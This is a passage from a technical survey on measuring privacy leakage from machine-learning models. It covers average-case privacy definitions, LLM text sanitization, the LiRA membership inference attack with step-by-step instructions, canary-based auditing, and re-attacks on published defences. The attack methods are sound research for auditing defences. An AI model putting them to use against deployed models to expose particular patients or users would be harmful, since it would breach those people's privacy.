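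Yao and colleagues found no meaningful relation between average distance and leakage, so a low score does not seem to be a useful warning either. For one modern generator, average distance had a correlation of 0.47 with the success of a black-box attack, meaning that tables further from the training data leaked more. This is the opposite of what a useful distance score would show, but the correlation is based on only ten tables and is probably noise.

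Researchers still use these scores. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) screens synthetic tables with a ratio of average distances over the numerical columns. That ratio would miss a row that copied someone's job, town and marital status, though the paper also runs two membership attacks. The scores are fine as a quick check for wholesale copying, but a pass gives almost no information about the privacy risk to the most unusual person in the table.

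### Text that a second model can no longer read

A language model can often infer someone's age or income even from scrubbed text. In a newer approach, developers ask one language model to rewrite the text and a second to guess the hidden facts. They count the rewrite as private if the second model's accuracy falls.

Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, object that an attacker's accuracy can fall because a rewrite misleads the attacker. In their example, someone posts about the birth of their first child, which suggests an age of 25 to 30. A good rewrite drops the detail and leaves the attacker unsure, while a bad one has the baby arrive during mid-term exams, so the attacker confidently guesses 20 to 22. Both hide the true age, but the second could lead an advertiser or an employer to treat the person wrongly.

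Paudel and colleagues therefore measured the attacker's confidence as well as its accuracy, comparing each, on a logarithmic scale, with what the attacker could infer from the topic of conversation alone. If the topic leaves an attacker at 50% on someone's gender, a rise to 90% accuracy counts as 0.85 bits of leakage. An attacker who is right 10% of the time but 90% confident scores −2.3 bits on accuracy and 0.85 on confidence, a pattern they call deception.

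Three models (Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-4.1) rewrote Reddit-style posts to hide age, gender, income or relationship status, and Llama, as the attacker, tried to infer what was hidden. Its accuracy and confidence both fell significantly whichever model did the rewriting, and the posts mostly kept their meaning. When the models were told to mislead, accuracy fell further, but confidence stayed higher than after an honest rewrite. Paudel and colleagues also say that deception often raises confidence above its original level, but part of their evidence is a test that failed to find a fall, which isn't evidence of a rise.

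The bigger weakness is the attacker, which had no information about how the rewriter worked and made a single guess per conversation. The posts were also synthetic. If a rewriter reliably swaps cues about gender, an attacker who learns this can reverse every guess, so being wrong 90% of the time about a yes-or-no fact becomes being right 90% of the time. Confidence scores from an attacker who doesn't know about the swap can't detect this. Published posts also stay online, where stronger models can try again.

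### Proofs that hold on average

Some researchers still use proofs but prove narrower guarantees. A weaker definition can average over some records or datasets rather than hold for every possible one, which usually requires less noise. Other proofs, such as the one for SELENA, a defence based on distillation, cover only certain attacks.

Averaging over people is the worst choice for a privacy definition because it can hide severe leakage about one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Its average leakage across people shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but that person has no privacy at all.

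*Membership inference privacy*

*Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that avoids that problem. In the definition, a hospital trains on a random half of a fixed pool of patients. The procedure has membership inference privacy at level η if, for every patient in the pool, no attacker who sees the result can guess whether that patient was in the chosen half with a success rate above 1/2 + η. The success rate is averaged over the random choice of the half and the procedure's own randomness. "Name and shame" does not meet this definition, because the attacker is always right about the victim.

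Differential privacy implies this property, with

η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) − 1/2

At ε = 1 that gives η = 0.23, which matches the 73% limit on the win rate in the previous section. The reverse is not true. Izzo and colleagues point out that a procedure could publish each training record in full with a very small probability and still satisfy their definition. If that probability were 1%, the hospital in the earlier example, with its 228,508 patients, would publish about 1,140 complete records. Yet the best attacker would be right about any given patient only 50.5% of the time, so η is 0.005. Differential privacy would allow this only with a δ of at least 0.01, which nobody should accept. Izzo and colleagues suggest checking the output before release.

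The definition has a second gap, which appears when a hospital releases more than one result. In the earlier example, two totals gave away Mr X's sickle cell trait. Suppose 10,000 patients in the pool have the trait. The number of them in a random half varies by about 49 either way, which hides whether Mr X is included. An attacker who sees the total would be right about him at most 50.4% of the time, and the hospital wouldn't need to add any noise. The total that leaves out Mr X is just as safe by itself, but the two together reveal with certainty whether he is in the chosen half. A small η for each release therefore guarantees nothing about both, whereas under differential privacy the ε values add up to a bound for the two together.

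In exchange, the method needs less noise. Differential privacy has to hide the largest change that any one record could cause, while Izzo and colleagues only need to cover how much the result typically varies from one random half to another, which they estimate by running the procedure on many random halves. In a contrived example based on dividing one by a sum, the noise for differential privacy grows exponentially with the number of records, while theirs stays constant. In their main experiment, they estimated how three variables vary together, using 500,000 records, and their method was more accurate than DP-SGD over most of the range they tested. However, DP-SGD's output was mostly noise, although an average over that many records should need very little, so the difference in accuracy is probably due more to the baseline than to the definition.

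*PAC privacy*

PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas proposed in *PAC Privacy* (2023), is based instead on how hard it is to reconstruct the data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The developer assumes that the data come from a known distribution and chooses what counts as a successful reconstruction, such as getting one patient's diagnosis right. PAC privacy guarantees that no attacker who knows the distribution and the procedure can succeed with more than a stated probability.

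The proof limits the mutual information between the data and the release, which measures how much an attacker can learn about the data from the release. If the mutual information is at most 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), an attacker who would have been right 50% of the time without the release can be right at most 57% of the time with it. To choose the noise, the developer runs the procedure many times on data drawn from the distribution and sees how much the output varies. This avoids analysing the code by hand, which helps with complicated software where a worst-case proof would be impossible or too loose to be useful. Unlike membership inference privacy, the definition also has rules for combining releases.

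All of this depends on the assumed distribution. A guarantee that averages over datasets can also be strong while giving a rare person little protection in the hospital's actual dataset, because that person appears in few of the simulated datasets.

*When an average is good enough*

Steinke and Ullman (2020) make the general objection in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that a guarantee relying on assumptions about the data is only as good as those assumptions. Statisticians make such assumptions all the time, but mistakes are harder to undo when privacy is at stake. An economist who wrongly assumes that incomes follow a bell curve can correct the estimate, but a hospital that wrongly assumes no patient is very unusual can't take back the exposure if its model reveals one. The people who break the assumption are also likely to need the most protection, because outliers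 are the easiest to single out.

The objection is weaker when the developer controls the randomness. If a hospital chooses half of its patients by a secret random draw, the main assumption behind membership inference privacy is true. But the hospital can then train on only half of its data, and the guarantee hides only whether someone was in the chosen half. An attacker may still learn that the person was in the original pool of patients, which is sensitive if the study is about a rare disease.

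An average-case proof is most useful for a single release from a broad pool, where being in the pool isn't sensitive and the procedure has no rare outcome that publishes somebody's record. There it is much better evidence than a list of failed attacks, because it covers attacks nobody has tried. For repeated releases about the same patients, PAC privacy at least gives a running total of leakage, but a hospital that can't justify the distribution it assumes shouldn't rely on either.

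## Attack experiments: measuring leakage for the most exposed person

A hospital without a privacy proof has to measure leakage, in practice by attacking its own model. Most published tests of privacy defences follow the same plan. The researchers take a public dataset, usually the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and train a model on a random half of it. Then they run a membership attack on all 50,000 images and count how often it is right. This gives 50,000 guesses from one trained model, so the test takes little compute. But the result is a single figure for the whole dataset, which can look reassuring even if one person is completely exposed.

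### Why a low error proves little

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set when the model's error on it is low. Carlini and colleagues ran it against a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new images correctly, and the attack guessed right 60% of the time. On the 1% of images with the lowest error, where the attack should be most confident that an image was in the training set, it was right only about 48% of the time. On the 1% with the highest error, it was always right that the image was not in the training set. So an attacker could use it to show that someone was absent from the data, but hardly ever that someone was present. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images.

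The attack does badly because some records are easy to classify. A model will recognise a clear photo of a ship whether or not it trained on that photo, so a low error is only weak evidence that it did. A better attack has to estimate what the model's error on a record would have been if it had not trained on that record.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, to make that estimate. It works as follows.

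1. **Train shadow models.** The attacker gathers data resembling the target model's training data, draws many random subsets and trains a model on each. Half of the subsets include the record in question and half don't.
2. **Score the record.** The attacker asks each shadow model for the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to a score, ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
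3. **Fit two normal distributions.** One describes the scores from models that trained on the record, and the other describes the scores from models that didn't. The attacker needs only two means and two standard deviations.
4. **Score the target model.** The attacker gets p from the hospital's model and converts it in the same way.
5. **Compare.** The attacker divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve, and says "in" if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

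When the two distributions are known exactly, no test catches more members at the same FPR than the likelihood-ratio test (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA has only estimates of the distributions and uses one number from the model, so stronger attacks may exist.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts diagnoses, and an attacker has the records of two patients. One has a common disease with the usual symptoms, and the other has a rare disease that looks like another disease. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every standard deviation be 1.

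| | Typical patient | Unusual patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score without the record | 4 (p = 98.2%) | −4 (p = 1.8%) |
| Mean score with the record | 4.5 (p = 98.9%) | 0 (p = 50%) |
| Score from the hospital's model | 4 (p = 98.2%) | 0 (p = 50%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.88 | 2,981 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.5% | 82% |

The simple attack would rate the typical patient as more likely to be a member, because the model is far more confident about that diagnosis. LiRA instead favours the unusual patient. That patient's score of 0 is at the centre of the "with" curve and four standard deviations above the centre of the "without" curve, so the likelihood ratio is e^(4²/2), or about 2,981. The typical patient's score is slightly more likely to come from a model trained without the record.

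The last row of the table shows how exposed each patient is when the attacker must keep false accusations to 0.1%. To do this, the attacker flags only scores more than 3.09 standard deviations above the "without" mean. For the unusual patient, that threshold is −0.91, and 82% of the models trained on the record score above it. For the typical patient, the threshold is 7.09, and 0.5% of the models trained on the record score above it.

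Each part of the attack matters. Carlini and colleagues started from the simple attack, with its TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and added one component at a time:

- A separate threshold for each record raised the TPR to 1.7%.
- Converting probabilities to scores raised it to 1.9%.
- Fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%.
- Querying the model on mirrored and shifted copies of each image, as well as the original, raised it to 8.4%.

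On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the full attack reached 27.6%. On a small language model it reached only 1.4%.

The attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge of the target model. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' data had no overlap with the target model's, although data from a different source weakened it. When the attacker guessed the wrong network design for a publicly available model, the TPR fell from 5% to 4%. Most of the benefit came from the first 64 shadow models. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high for a non-member. It reached a TPR of 7.1%, and the attacker can train the shadow models before choosing any victims. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that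 LiRA is much weaker against models whose developers took care to prevent overfitting.

### From average accuracy to a single person

Early studies reported the attacker's average accuracy across everyone. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it can rank attacks in the wrong order. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the simple attack had an accuracy of 59.4% but caught nobody at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An older attack that concentrates on outliers had an accuracy of 53.5% and caught 2.2% of members at that rate. AUC has a similar weakness, because over half of it depends on how the attack does at false positive rates above 50%, where no real attacker would operate.

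The TPR at a low FPR is the share of members an attacker can identify while making few false accusations. This measure suits personal data, but not every use of these attacks. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a copyright owner searching a model's training data for stolen works. The owner would rather check some false alarms than miss a work, so the useful measure is how many non-members the attack can rule out while missing almost no members.

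Even so, a share of the members is a fact about the dataset, and someone deciding whether to let a hospital use their record wants to know about that record. "Name and shame", the absurd defence that exposes one fixed person and nobody else, shows how far apart the two can be. Let D be the full set of records, half of them members chosen at random. For everyone except the victim, the attacker can only guess, and so flags members and non-members at the same rate. When the victim is a member, the attacker correctly flags one extra person. When the victim isn't, the attacker correctly leaves one extra person alone. Averaged over many random splits, the effect is tiny:

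TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records, 1/|D| is 0.002%. An attacker who flags 0.1% of non-members therefore catches at most 0.102% of members, which looks the same as guessing, even though the victim's own TPR is 100% at an FPR of zero.

Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate for the most vulnerable record in the dataset. Differential privacy also limits what can leak about a single record, but it does so for every possible dataset, while this measure covers only one real dataset.

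### Twenty thousand models

To find out how much the choice of measure matters on ordinary data, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models with no privacy protection, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 images. They used 64 as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. This gave them a grid of attack scores with a row for each attacked model and a column for each image.

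The usual evaluation takes one model, sets a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of the images that model didn't train on, and counts how many of its training images the attack catches. Aerni and colleagues did this for every model and averaged the results. Using the same attack and scores, they also took one image at a time and set a threshold that wrongly flags it in 0.1% of the models that didn't train on it.

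| Images | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 4% |
| The 500 most exposed, pooled | 63% |
| The single most exposed | 99.9% |

An attacker would almost never miss the most exposed image, but the standard evaluation gives a figure of 4%. Even the figure for the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the dataset, far understates the worst case, because exposure drops quickly after the first few images.

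Some of the images at the top of the list have the wrong label, such as pictures of people labelled "truck" in CIFAR-10. Others are ambiguous, such as a bird sitting on a car, or odd, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane with no visible wings. They resemble the unusual patient in the worked example. A model that was not trained on a picture of people labelled "truck" will give that label a very low probability, and a model that has memorised the picture will give it a high one, so the two curves hardly overlap.

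Carlini and colleagues had tested this explanation directly by adding 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10 and measuring how far apart the two curves were for each image. Pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection were slightly more exposed than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Pictures of unrelated objects with random labels were more exposed still, and CIFAR-10 images with random labels were the most exposed.

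*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured risk for each patient and found that the number of patients with high attack success rose substantially with model size. Attack success was disproportionately high for underrepresented groups, whether the researchers grouped patients by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan. Earlier studies had found attacks no better than chance, but according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, they had looked only at the average risk across all patients. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), the researchers call for developers to check the risk to individual patients before releasing a model.

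The same sensitivity to one person's record may harm that person even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. A model could therefore misdiagnose the people whose data it was trained on.

### How far to trust the measurements

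*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors that inflate LiRA's figures.

The usual evaluation applies one threshold to every record, so an FPR of 0.1% is only an average, and the attack may wrongly flag some people far more often and others never. Jälkö and colleagues rescale each record's scores, using the mean and standard deviation from shadow models that didn't train on it, so that one threshold gives the same FPR for everyone. In their experiments, the unscaled method overestimated the average TPR. The 4% for CIFAR-10 may therefore be somewhat too high, in which case the gap between the average and the worst case is even wider.

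The other error also affects the worst case. Researchers usually train all their shadow models on halves of one fixed dataset. These halves overlap heavily, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. The variance of their scores can therefore come out at about half its true value, which makes the two curves look narrower and easier to tell apart than they should.

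A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image. If both curves have the same width, a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1% means their centres are about 6.2 standard deviations apart. Doubling the variance reduces that to 4.4, and the TPR at the same FPR falls to about 90%. This is the largest correction the simple formula allows, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the overlap doesn't affect. It also assumes the attacker doesn't know which pool the training images came from, since one who does can use the narrower curves. Either way, this image is more than twenty times as exposed as the average suggests.

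Reliable figures for one person also require a great many models. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags at a very low FPR changes considerably when the developer retrains the model with different random choices. The ranking of records by risk is more stable, but a ranking from one run still can't reliably identify the few most exposed records. A hospital that attacks its model once and protects only the patients it flags would probably miss others who are just as exposed.

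### Canaries as stand-ins for the most exposed record

Training 20,000 models to evaluate each new defence is impractical. The number is so large because measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% requires thousands of guesses about records that were not in the training data. If all the guesses concern one record, each guess needs its own model.

Aerni and colleagues get around this with canaries, which are records that the tester plants in the training data to measure how far the most exposed records leak. Many canaries can share a model, so each model yields many guesses. Their procedure has four steps:

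1. Choose 500 canaries that should be about as exposed as the worst real record. For ordinary training, these are images with random wrong labels.
2. Train 64 models. All of them see the same 49,500 other images, and each canary goes into the training data of a random half of the models.
3. Attack each model in turn with LiRA, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Pool the guesses about the canaries, ignore all other images, and report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

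This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about canaries that the attacked model didn't train on. An FPR of 0.1% then means 16 false positives, which is enough for a usable estimate and requires 64 models instead of 20,000.

Aerni and colleagues checked the shortcut against the 20,000 models. Choosing 500 images at random would give roughly the population figure of 4%, and the 500 most exposed real images give 63%. The result for the 500 mislabelled canaries is close to that for the single most exposed image at every false positive rate. The canaries lowered an undefended model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 94.1%. Keeping the other 49,500 images fixed could in principle help the attacker, but the results hardly changed when Aerni and colleagues varied them as well.

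Good canaries have to be exposed individually, so they can't share a pattern that the model could learn. A model must memorise a single picture of a boat on land, but it can learn the pattern from five hundred such pictures, and each one then stands out much less. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because learning one doesn't help the model to predict another.

Canaries also have to suit the defence. Some training methods first learn to recognise images without using any labels, so a wrong label doesn't make an image stand out at that stage. Against such methods, Aerni and colleagues planted pictures from outside CIFAR-10, each from a different class of object, and measured more than twice the leakage that mislabelled images showed. SELENA, the distillation defence with a partial proof, needed another kind of canary. Its proof covers what the defence reveals about a record when someone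 queries that record, but the defence can still reveal the record through a very similar one. The most exposed images were therefore mislabelled ones with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data. Standard canaries would have shown much lower leakage for these defences.

There is no general method for finding the right canaries. Aerni and colleagues study how each defence works and try out candidates, and they say that their choices may not be the best. A high TPR on canaries is solid evidence of leakage, at least for records like them. A low TPR, like any failed attack, doesn't rule out leakage, because a kind of record that nobody thought to plant might leak far more.

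Canaries can also overstate leakage, as Jälkö and colleagues point out, because real records may be less exposed than planted ones. Mislabelled images are a fair test for CIFAR-10, which contains real labelling errors. Mislabelled records would be a less fair test for a hospital database in which two doctors had checked every diagnosis, although it would still contain patients with rare diseases.

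The developers of a defence usually choose the canaries used to test it, which creates a conflict of interest. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Paper highlight* that developers have no incentive to look for stronger tests, because the extra work can only make their defence look worse and their paper harder to publish. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and adds that it is hard to start trying to break something you have just built and believe in.

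### Removing the exposed records exposes others

If a few odd records carry most of the risk, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data, measured LiRA's accuracy on each image, removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment on the remaining 45,000.

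Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. If the other images had stayed as safe as they were, the figure would have dropped to 0.1%. It dropped only to 0.6%, because some images that had been safe were now exposed.

They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noisy measurement.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same in both.
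- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Limited memory.** Perhaps a model can memorise only so many oddities, and removing some makes room for others. But when they replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, the remaining images were no safer.
- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they deleted 5,275 near-identical images.
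- **Removing too many at once.** Taking out 100 images at a time and measuring again after each round gave nearly the same result.

Their explanation is that an image's exposure depends on its neighbours. A strange picture can hide a slightly less strange one that resembles it, and when the first is gone, the second becomes the outlier. They tested this on the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding any with duplicates. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attacker's advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just the 25 most influential images for each one produced over half of that increase. For ten images chosen at random, removing 25 influential neighbours raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42, so the effect is strongest for records that were already close to being outliers.

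Suppose a hospital's data include two patients with the same rare disease. If one of them withdraws consent and the hospital retrains its model without that record, the other becomes the only example of the disease and may be much easier to detect. Patients who learn that they are at high risk are probably the most likely to withdraw, and their choices could reduce the protection of those who remain. An attacker who could request deletions might exploit this by asking the hospital to delete records that shield a particular target.

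The result of an attack experiment therefore applies only to the dataset that the researchers tested, and a hospital would have to repeat the experiment whenever its records changed. A differentially private procedure avoids this problem because its limit on leakage for each remaining patient is the same whoever else has left, although retraining counts as a new release and adds to the total ε.

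## Published defences attacked again and compared with DP-SGD at equal accuracy

Most published defences against membership inference did well in their developers' own tests. Other researchers have since tested several of them with attacks designed for each defence, and have usually found far more leakage. They have also found that DP-SGD often protects people better than other defences of similar accuracy, even when it adds too little noise to give a meaningful guarantee.

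### MemGuard and adversarial regularisation

Adversarial regularisation, from 2018, trains a model to resist an attack while it learns its main task. At each step, a second neural network learns to tell the model's outputs on training records from its outputs on other records. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce both its error on the main task and the second network's accuracy.

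MemGuard, from 2019, leaves training unchanged and adds a little noise to the finished model's output probabilities. For a hospital's diagnostic model, it would choose noise that keeps the top diagnosis the same and makes the developer's own attack network output exactly 0.5, which means the network gives even odds that the patient was in the training data.

The original evaluations of both defences reported attack accuracies close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, attacked the same defences without a neural network. They compared a single number from the model's output, such as the probability of the correct label, with a threshold. They used shadow models to set a threshold for each class, because some classes are harder than others.

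| Defence | Data | Attack accuracy, developers' test | Attack accuracy, Song and Mittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Purchases | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Hospital stays | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Locations | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Hospital stays | 50.3% | 74.2% |

The developers had used only neural networks as attackers, and these do badly with poor settings, such as the wrong number of layers. MemGuard's test was also partly circular, because its developers tested the noise against the same kind of network they had chosen it to defeat. Adversarial regularisation gave some protection, but no more than early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its records too closely. Song and Mittal recommend comparing every new defence with early stopping and testing it against an attacker who knows how it works.

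### Why hiding the probabilities fails

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues called MemGuard's approach confidence masking. Their attacker makes slightly altered copies of the target record and checks how many the model still gets right, without using the model's probabilities.

Suppose a hospital's model labels scans, and an attacker makes 18 versions of one patient's scan by shifting or mirroring it. A model trained on that scan might label 16 of them correctly, while models trained without it might label only 5 correctly. Confidence masking can't hide this difference because it doesn't change the labels, and a defence that did change them would make the model less accurate. A hospital that returns only the top diagnosis therefore can't assume that membership attacks will fail.

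### Five newer approaches

Aerni and colleagues tested five approaches on CIFAR-10, leaving out MemGuard and other defences that researchers had already broken. They tuned each one to give the best protection it could while still classifying at least 88% of new images correctly. First they ran the usual test, LiRA on randomly chosen images. Then they used an adaptive attack where they thought LiRA was the wrong tool, and aimed the attack at canaries that suited the defence. All the true positive rates below are at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A network with no defence scored 13.4% on the usual test and 100% on canaries. (Its training set was nearly twice as large as those of the 20,000 models in the previous section, which scored 4%, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

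**HAMP** relies on confidence masking. During training, it discourages the model from being very sure of any answer. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP also runs it on images of random noise and reports the probabilities from the noise, reordered to match the ranking in the real answer. If the model gives 97% to "cat" and 2% to "dog", and the noise produces 31%, 14% and smaller numbers, HAMP reports 31% for "cat" and 14% for "dog".

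LiRA needs the real probabilities, and it caught only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues switched to a label-only attack that used 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image. They trained a simple classifier on shadow models to turn the 18 right-or-wrong answers into a guess about membership. This attack caught 28.5% of mislabelled canaries, and Modi and colleagues later reproduced that figure with their own code. It probably still understates the leakage, because LiRA caught more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack when Aerni and colleagues removed the masking step. A better label-only attack might come closer to LiRA's result.

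**RelaxLoss** sets a floor for the model's training error. When the average error on a batch falls below the floor, a training step raises it again. Aerni and colleagues had no reason to change the attack, LiRA, so they changed only the targets. LiRA identified 2.2% of members among random images and 74.1% of mislabelled canaries. A likely reason for the gap is that the floor applies to the batch average, so the model can keep a moderate error on ordinary images and still memorise an odd one.

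*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) shows that a weak attack can make RelaxLoss look more protective than it is. On mislabelled CIFAR-10 canaries, an attack that uses one threshold for every image caught 23.4% of members without a defence and 1.1% with RelaxLoss, an apparent reduction of more than 95%. A version of LiRA that uses only shadow models trained without the target caught 97.0% without a defence and 69.2% with RelaxLoss.

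**SELENA** trains 25 teacher models on overlapping parts of the data and then trains a student on their predictions. For each training image, the student learns only from teachers that weren't trained on that image, so it should behave on its training images as it would on new ones. However, SELENA's proof covers only what the teachers' predictions on an image reveal about that image, while the student also learns from their predictions on all the other images.

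If the training data contain a bird wrongly labelled "airplane" and a second, nearly identical bird, teachers trained on the first picture but not the second will tend to label the second an airplane, and the student learns this from them. Aerni and colleagues confirmed the effect by attacking the teachers directly. Querying the teachers on a mislabelled image did no better than guessing, but querying them on its nearest neighbour revealed about as much as attacking the finished student did.

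LiRA identified 6.8% of members among random images, 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% of mislabelled canaries with a duplicate. The last figure is close to the most the attack could achieve, because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When the duplicates were always included, LiRA identified 99.7%, although that setup resembles one where an attacker can plant copies. SELENA's developers had expected such pairs to be rare, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". Hospital data may well contain more such pairs, since patients return with the same complaint and staff sometimes enter the wrong code.

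**Data-free distillation** trains a teacher model on the private images, then trains a generator to produce synthetic images that give similar internal statistics in the teacher. A student model then learns to match the teacher's outputs on the synthetic images, so it never sees a private one. Some researchers had argued that this is private based on a visual comparison of the synthetic and private images.

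This defence looked like the safest of the five on the usual test, where the attack had a TPR of 1.3%, but the same attack had a TPR of 72.2% on mislabelled canaries. The student's training images contain none of the canaries, so it must have learned about them from the teacher, through either the teacher's answers or the generator. Aerni and colleagues leave the exact route to later work. They also tried to build a stronger attack for this defence and failed, so the true leakage may be higher.

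**Self-supervised learning** does most of its training without labels, though it was not designed as a privacy defence. An encoder network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. A small classifier then learns the labels from the encoder's outputs. LiRA attacked only this classifier, which is the final layer, and identified 5.8% of members when the encoder was trained with SimCLR and 2.0% with MoCo.

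Aerni and colleagues attacked the encoder instead. They measured how similar its outputs were for two altered copies of an image, since an encoder should produce unusually similar outputs for an image it trained on. With ImageNet images as canaries in place of mislabelled ones, the attack caught 40.6% of the canaries for SimCLR and 65.0% for MoCo. These results require direct access to the encoder. When the attacker saw only the final outputs, the new attack raised the TPR on random images from 5.8% to 7.1% for SimCLR and from 2.0% to 3.6% for MoCo.

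### DP-SGD at the same accuracy

None of the original evaluations of these five approaches included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They typically used basic DP-SGD, without later improvements, and kept ε at around 8 or below. At ε = 8, even the much improved training of De and colleagues reached only 81.4% from scratch, so a defence that scores 88% or more will always look more useful. But such a defence has no guarantee, so the DP-SGD model it is compared with does not need a meaningful ε.

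Aerni and colleagues therefore treated DP-SGD as another empirical defence. For this version, heuristic DP-SGD, they used the improved training methods, such as averaging the gradients of eight altered copies of each image before clipping, and reduced the noise until the accuracy was competitive. The table orders the models by their accuracy when trained with canaries.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR, random images | TPR, canaries |
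|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
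| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

At about 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD, and the other defences leaked more than HAMP. Against the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy, the attack had a TPR of 9.5%. SELENA and data-free distillation were slightly more accurate but leaked at least 5.5 times as much. In the usual test on random images, however, data-free distillation appears both more accurate and more private than this DP-SGD model.

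### Why noise too small for a proof can still help

A guarantee at ε = 3,600 doesn't rule out any attack, so the proof can't explain these results. The proof has to cover an attacker who sees the noisy sum at every training step, knows all the other records, and can subtract them to look for the target's gradient. In the 88% model, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 times the clipping limit, so a record whose gradient reaches the limit stands out by five standard deviations in a single step. In the 91% model, it stands out by 160 standard deviations. Someone who only has the finished model can't do this subtraction, because hundreds or thousands of later steps have mixed the record's effect with that of the other records.

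Clipping probably helps too, because it limits how much each picture can change the model in one step. A mislabelled picture tends to have a large gradient because the model keeps getting it wrong, so in ordinary training it changes the model much more than a typical picture does. The number of passes over the data may also matter. The 91% model made only 16, compared with 200 for the undefended network, and a model that sees each picture fewer times has less chance to memorise it. The experiment compares complete training procedures, so it can't show how much each factor contributes.

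*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) reports a similar effect from light noise on less accurate models. On CIFAR-10, the noise cut the best attack's TPR at 1% FPR from 15.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. Accuracy fell by about as much on the purchase data, from 90% to 87%.

Aerni and colleagues point out that the DP-SGD analysis is tight in worst-case settings, which may be artificial, and that nobody has a matching theory for natural data. A developer who relies on heuristic DP-SGD therefore has the same kind of evidence as the developers of HAMP or SELENA, which is that the attacks tried so far did badly. The evidence for heuristic DP-SGD is somewhat better because Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result. They also know of no attack on the final model that adapts to DP-SGD and beats LiRA.

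### Accuracy that depends on memorising

Heuristic DP-SGD no longer protected the canaries well when Aerni and colleagues tried to raise its accuracy to 92%. Halving the noise and training for longer raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 91.8%, while the TPR on canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this model and leaked less, but both had a TPR above 50%, so neither is suitable for sensitive data.

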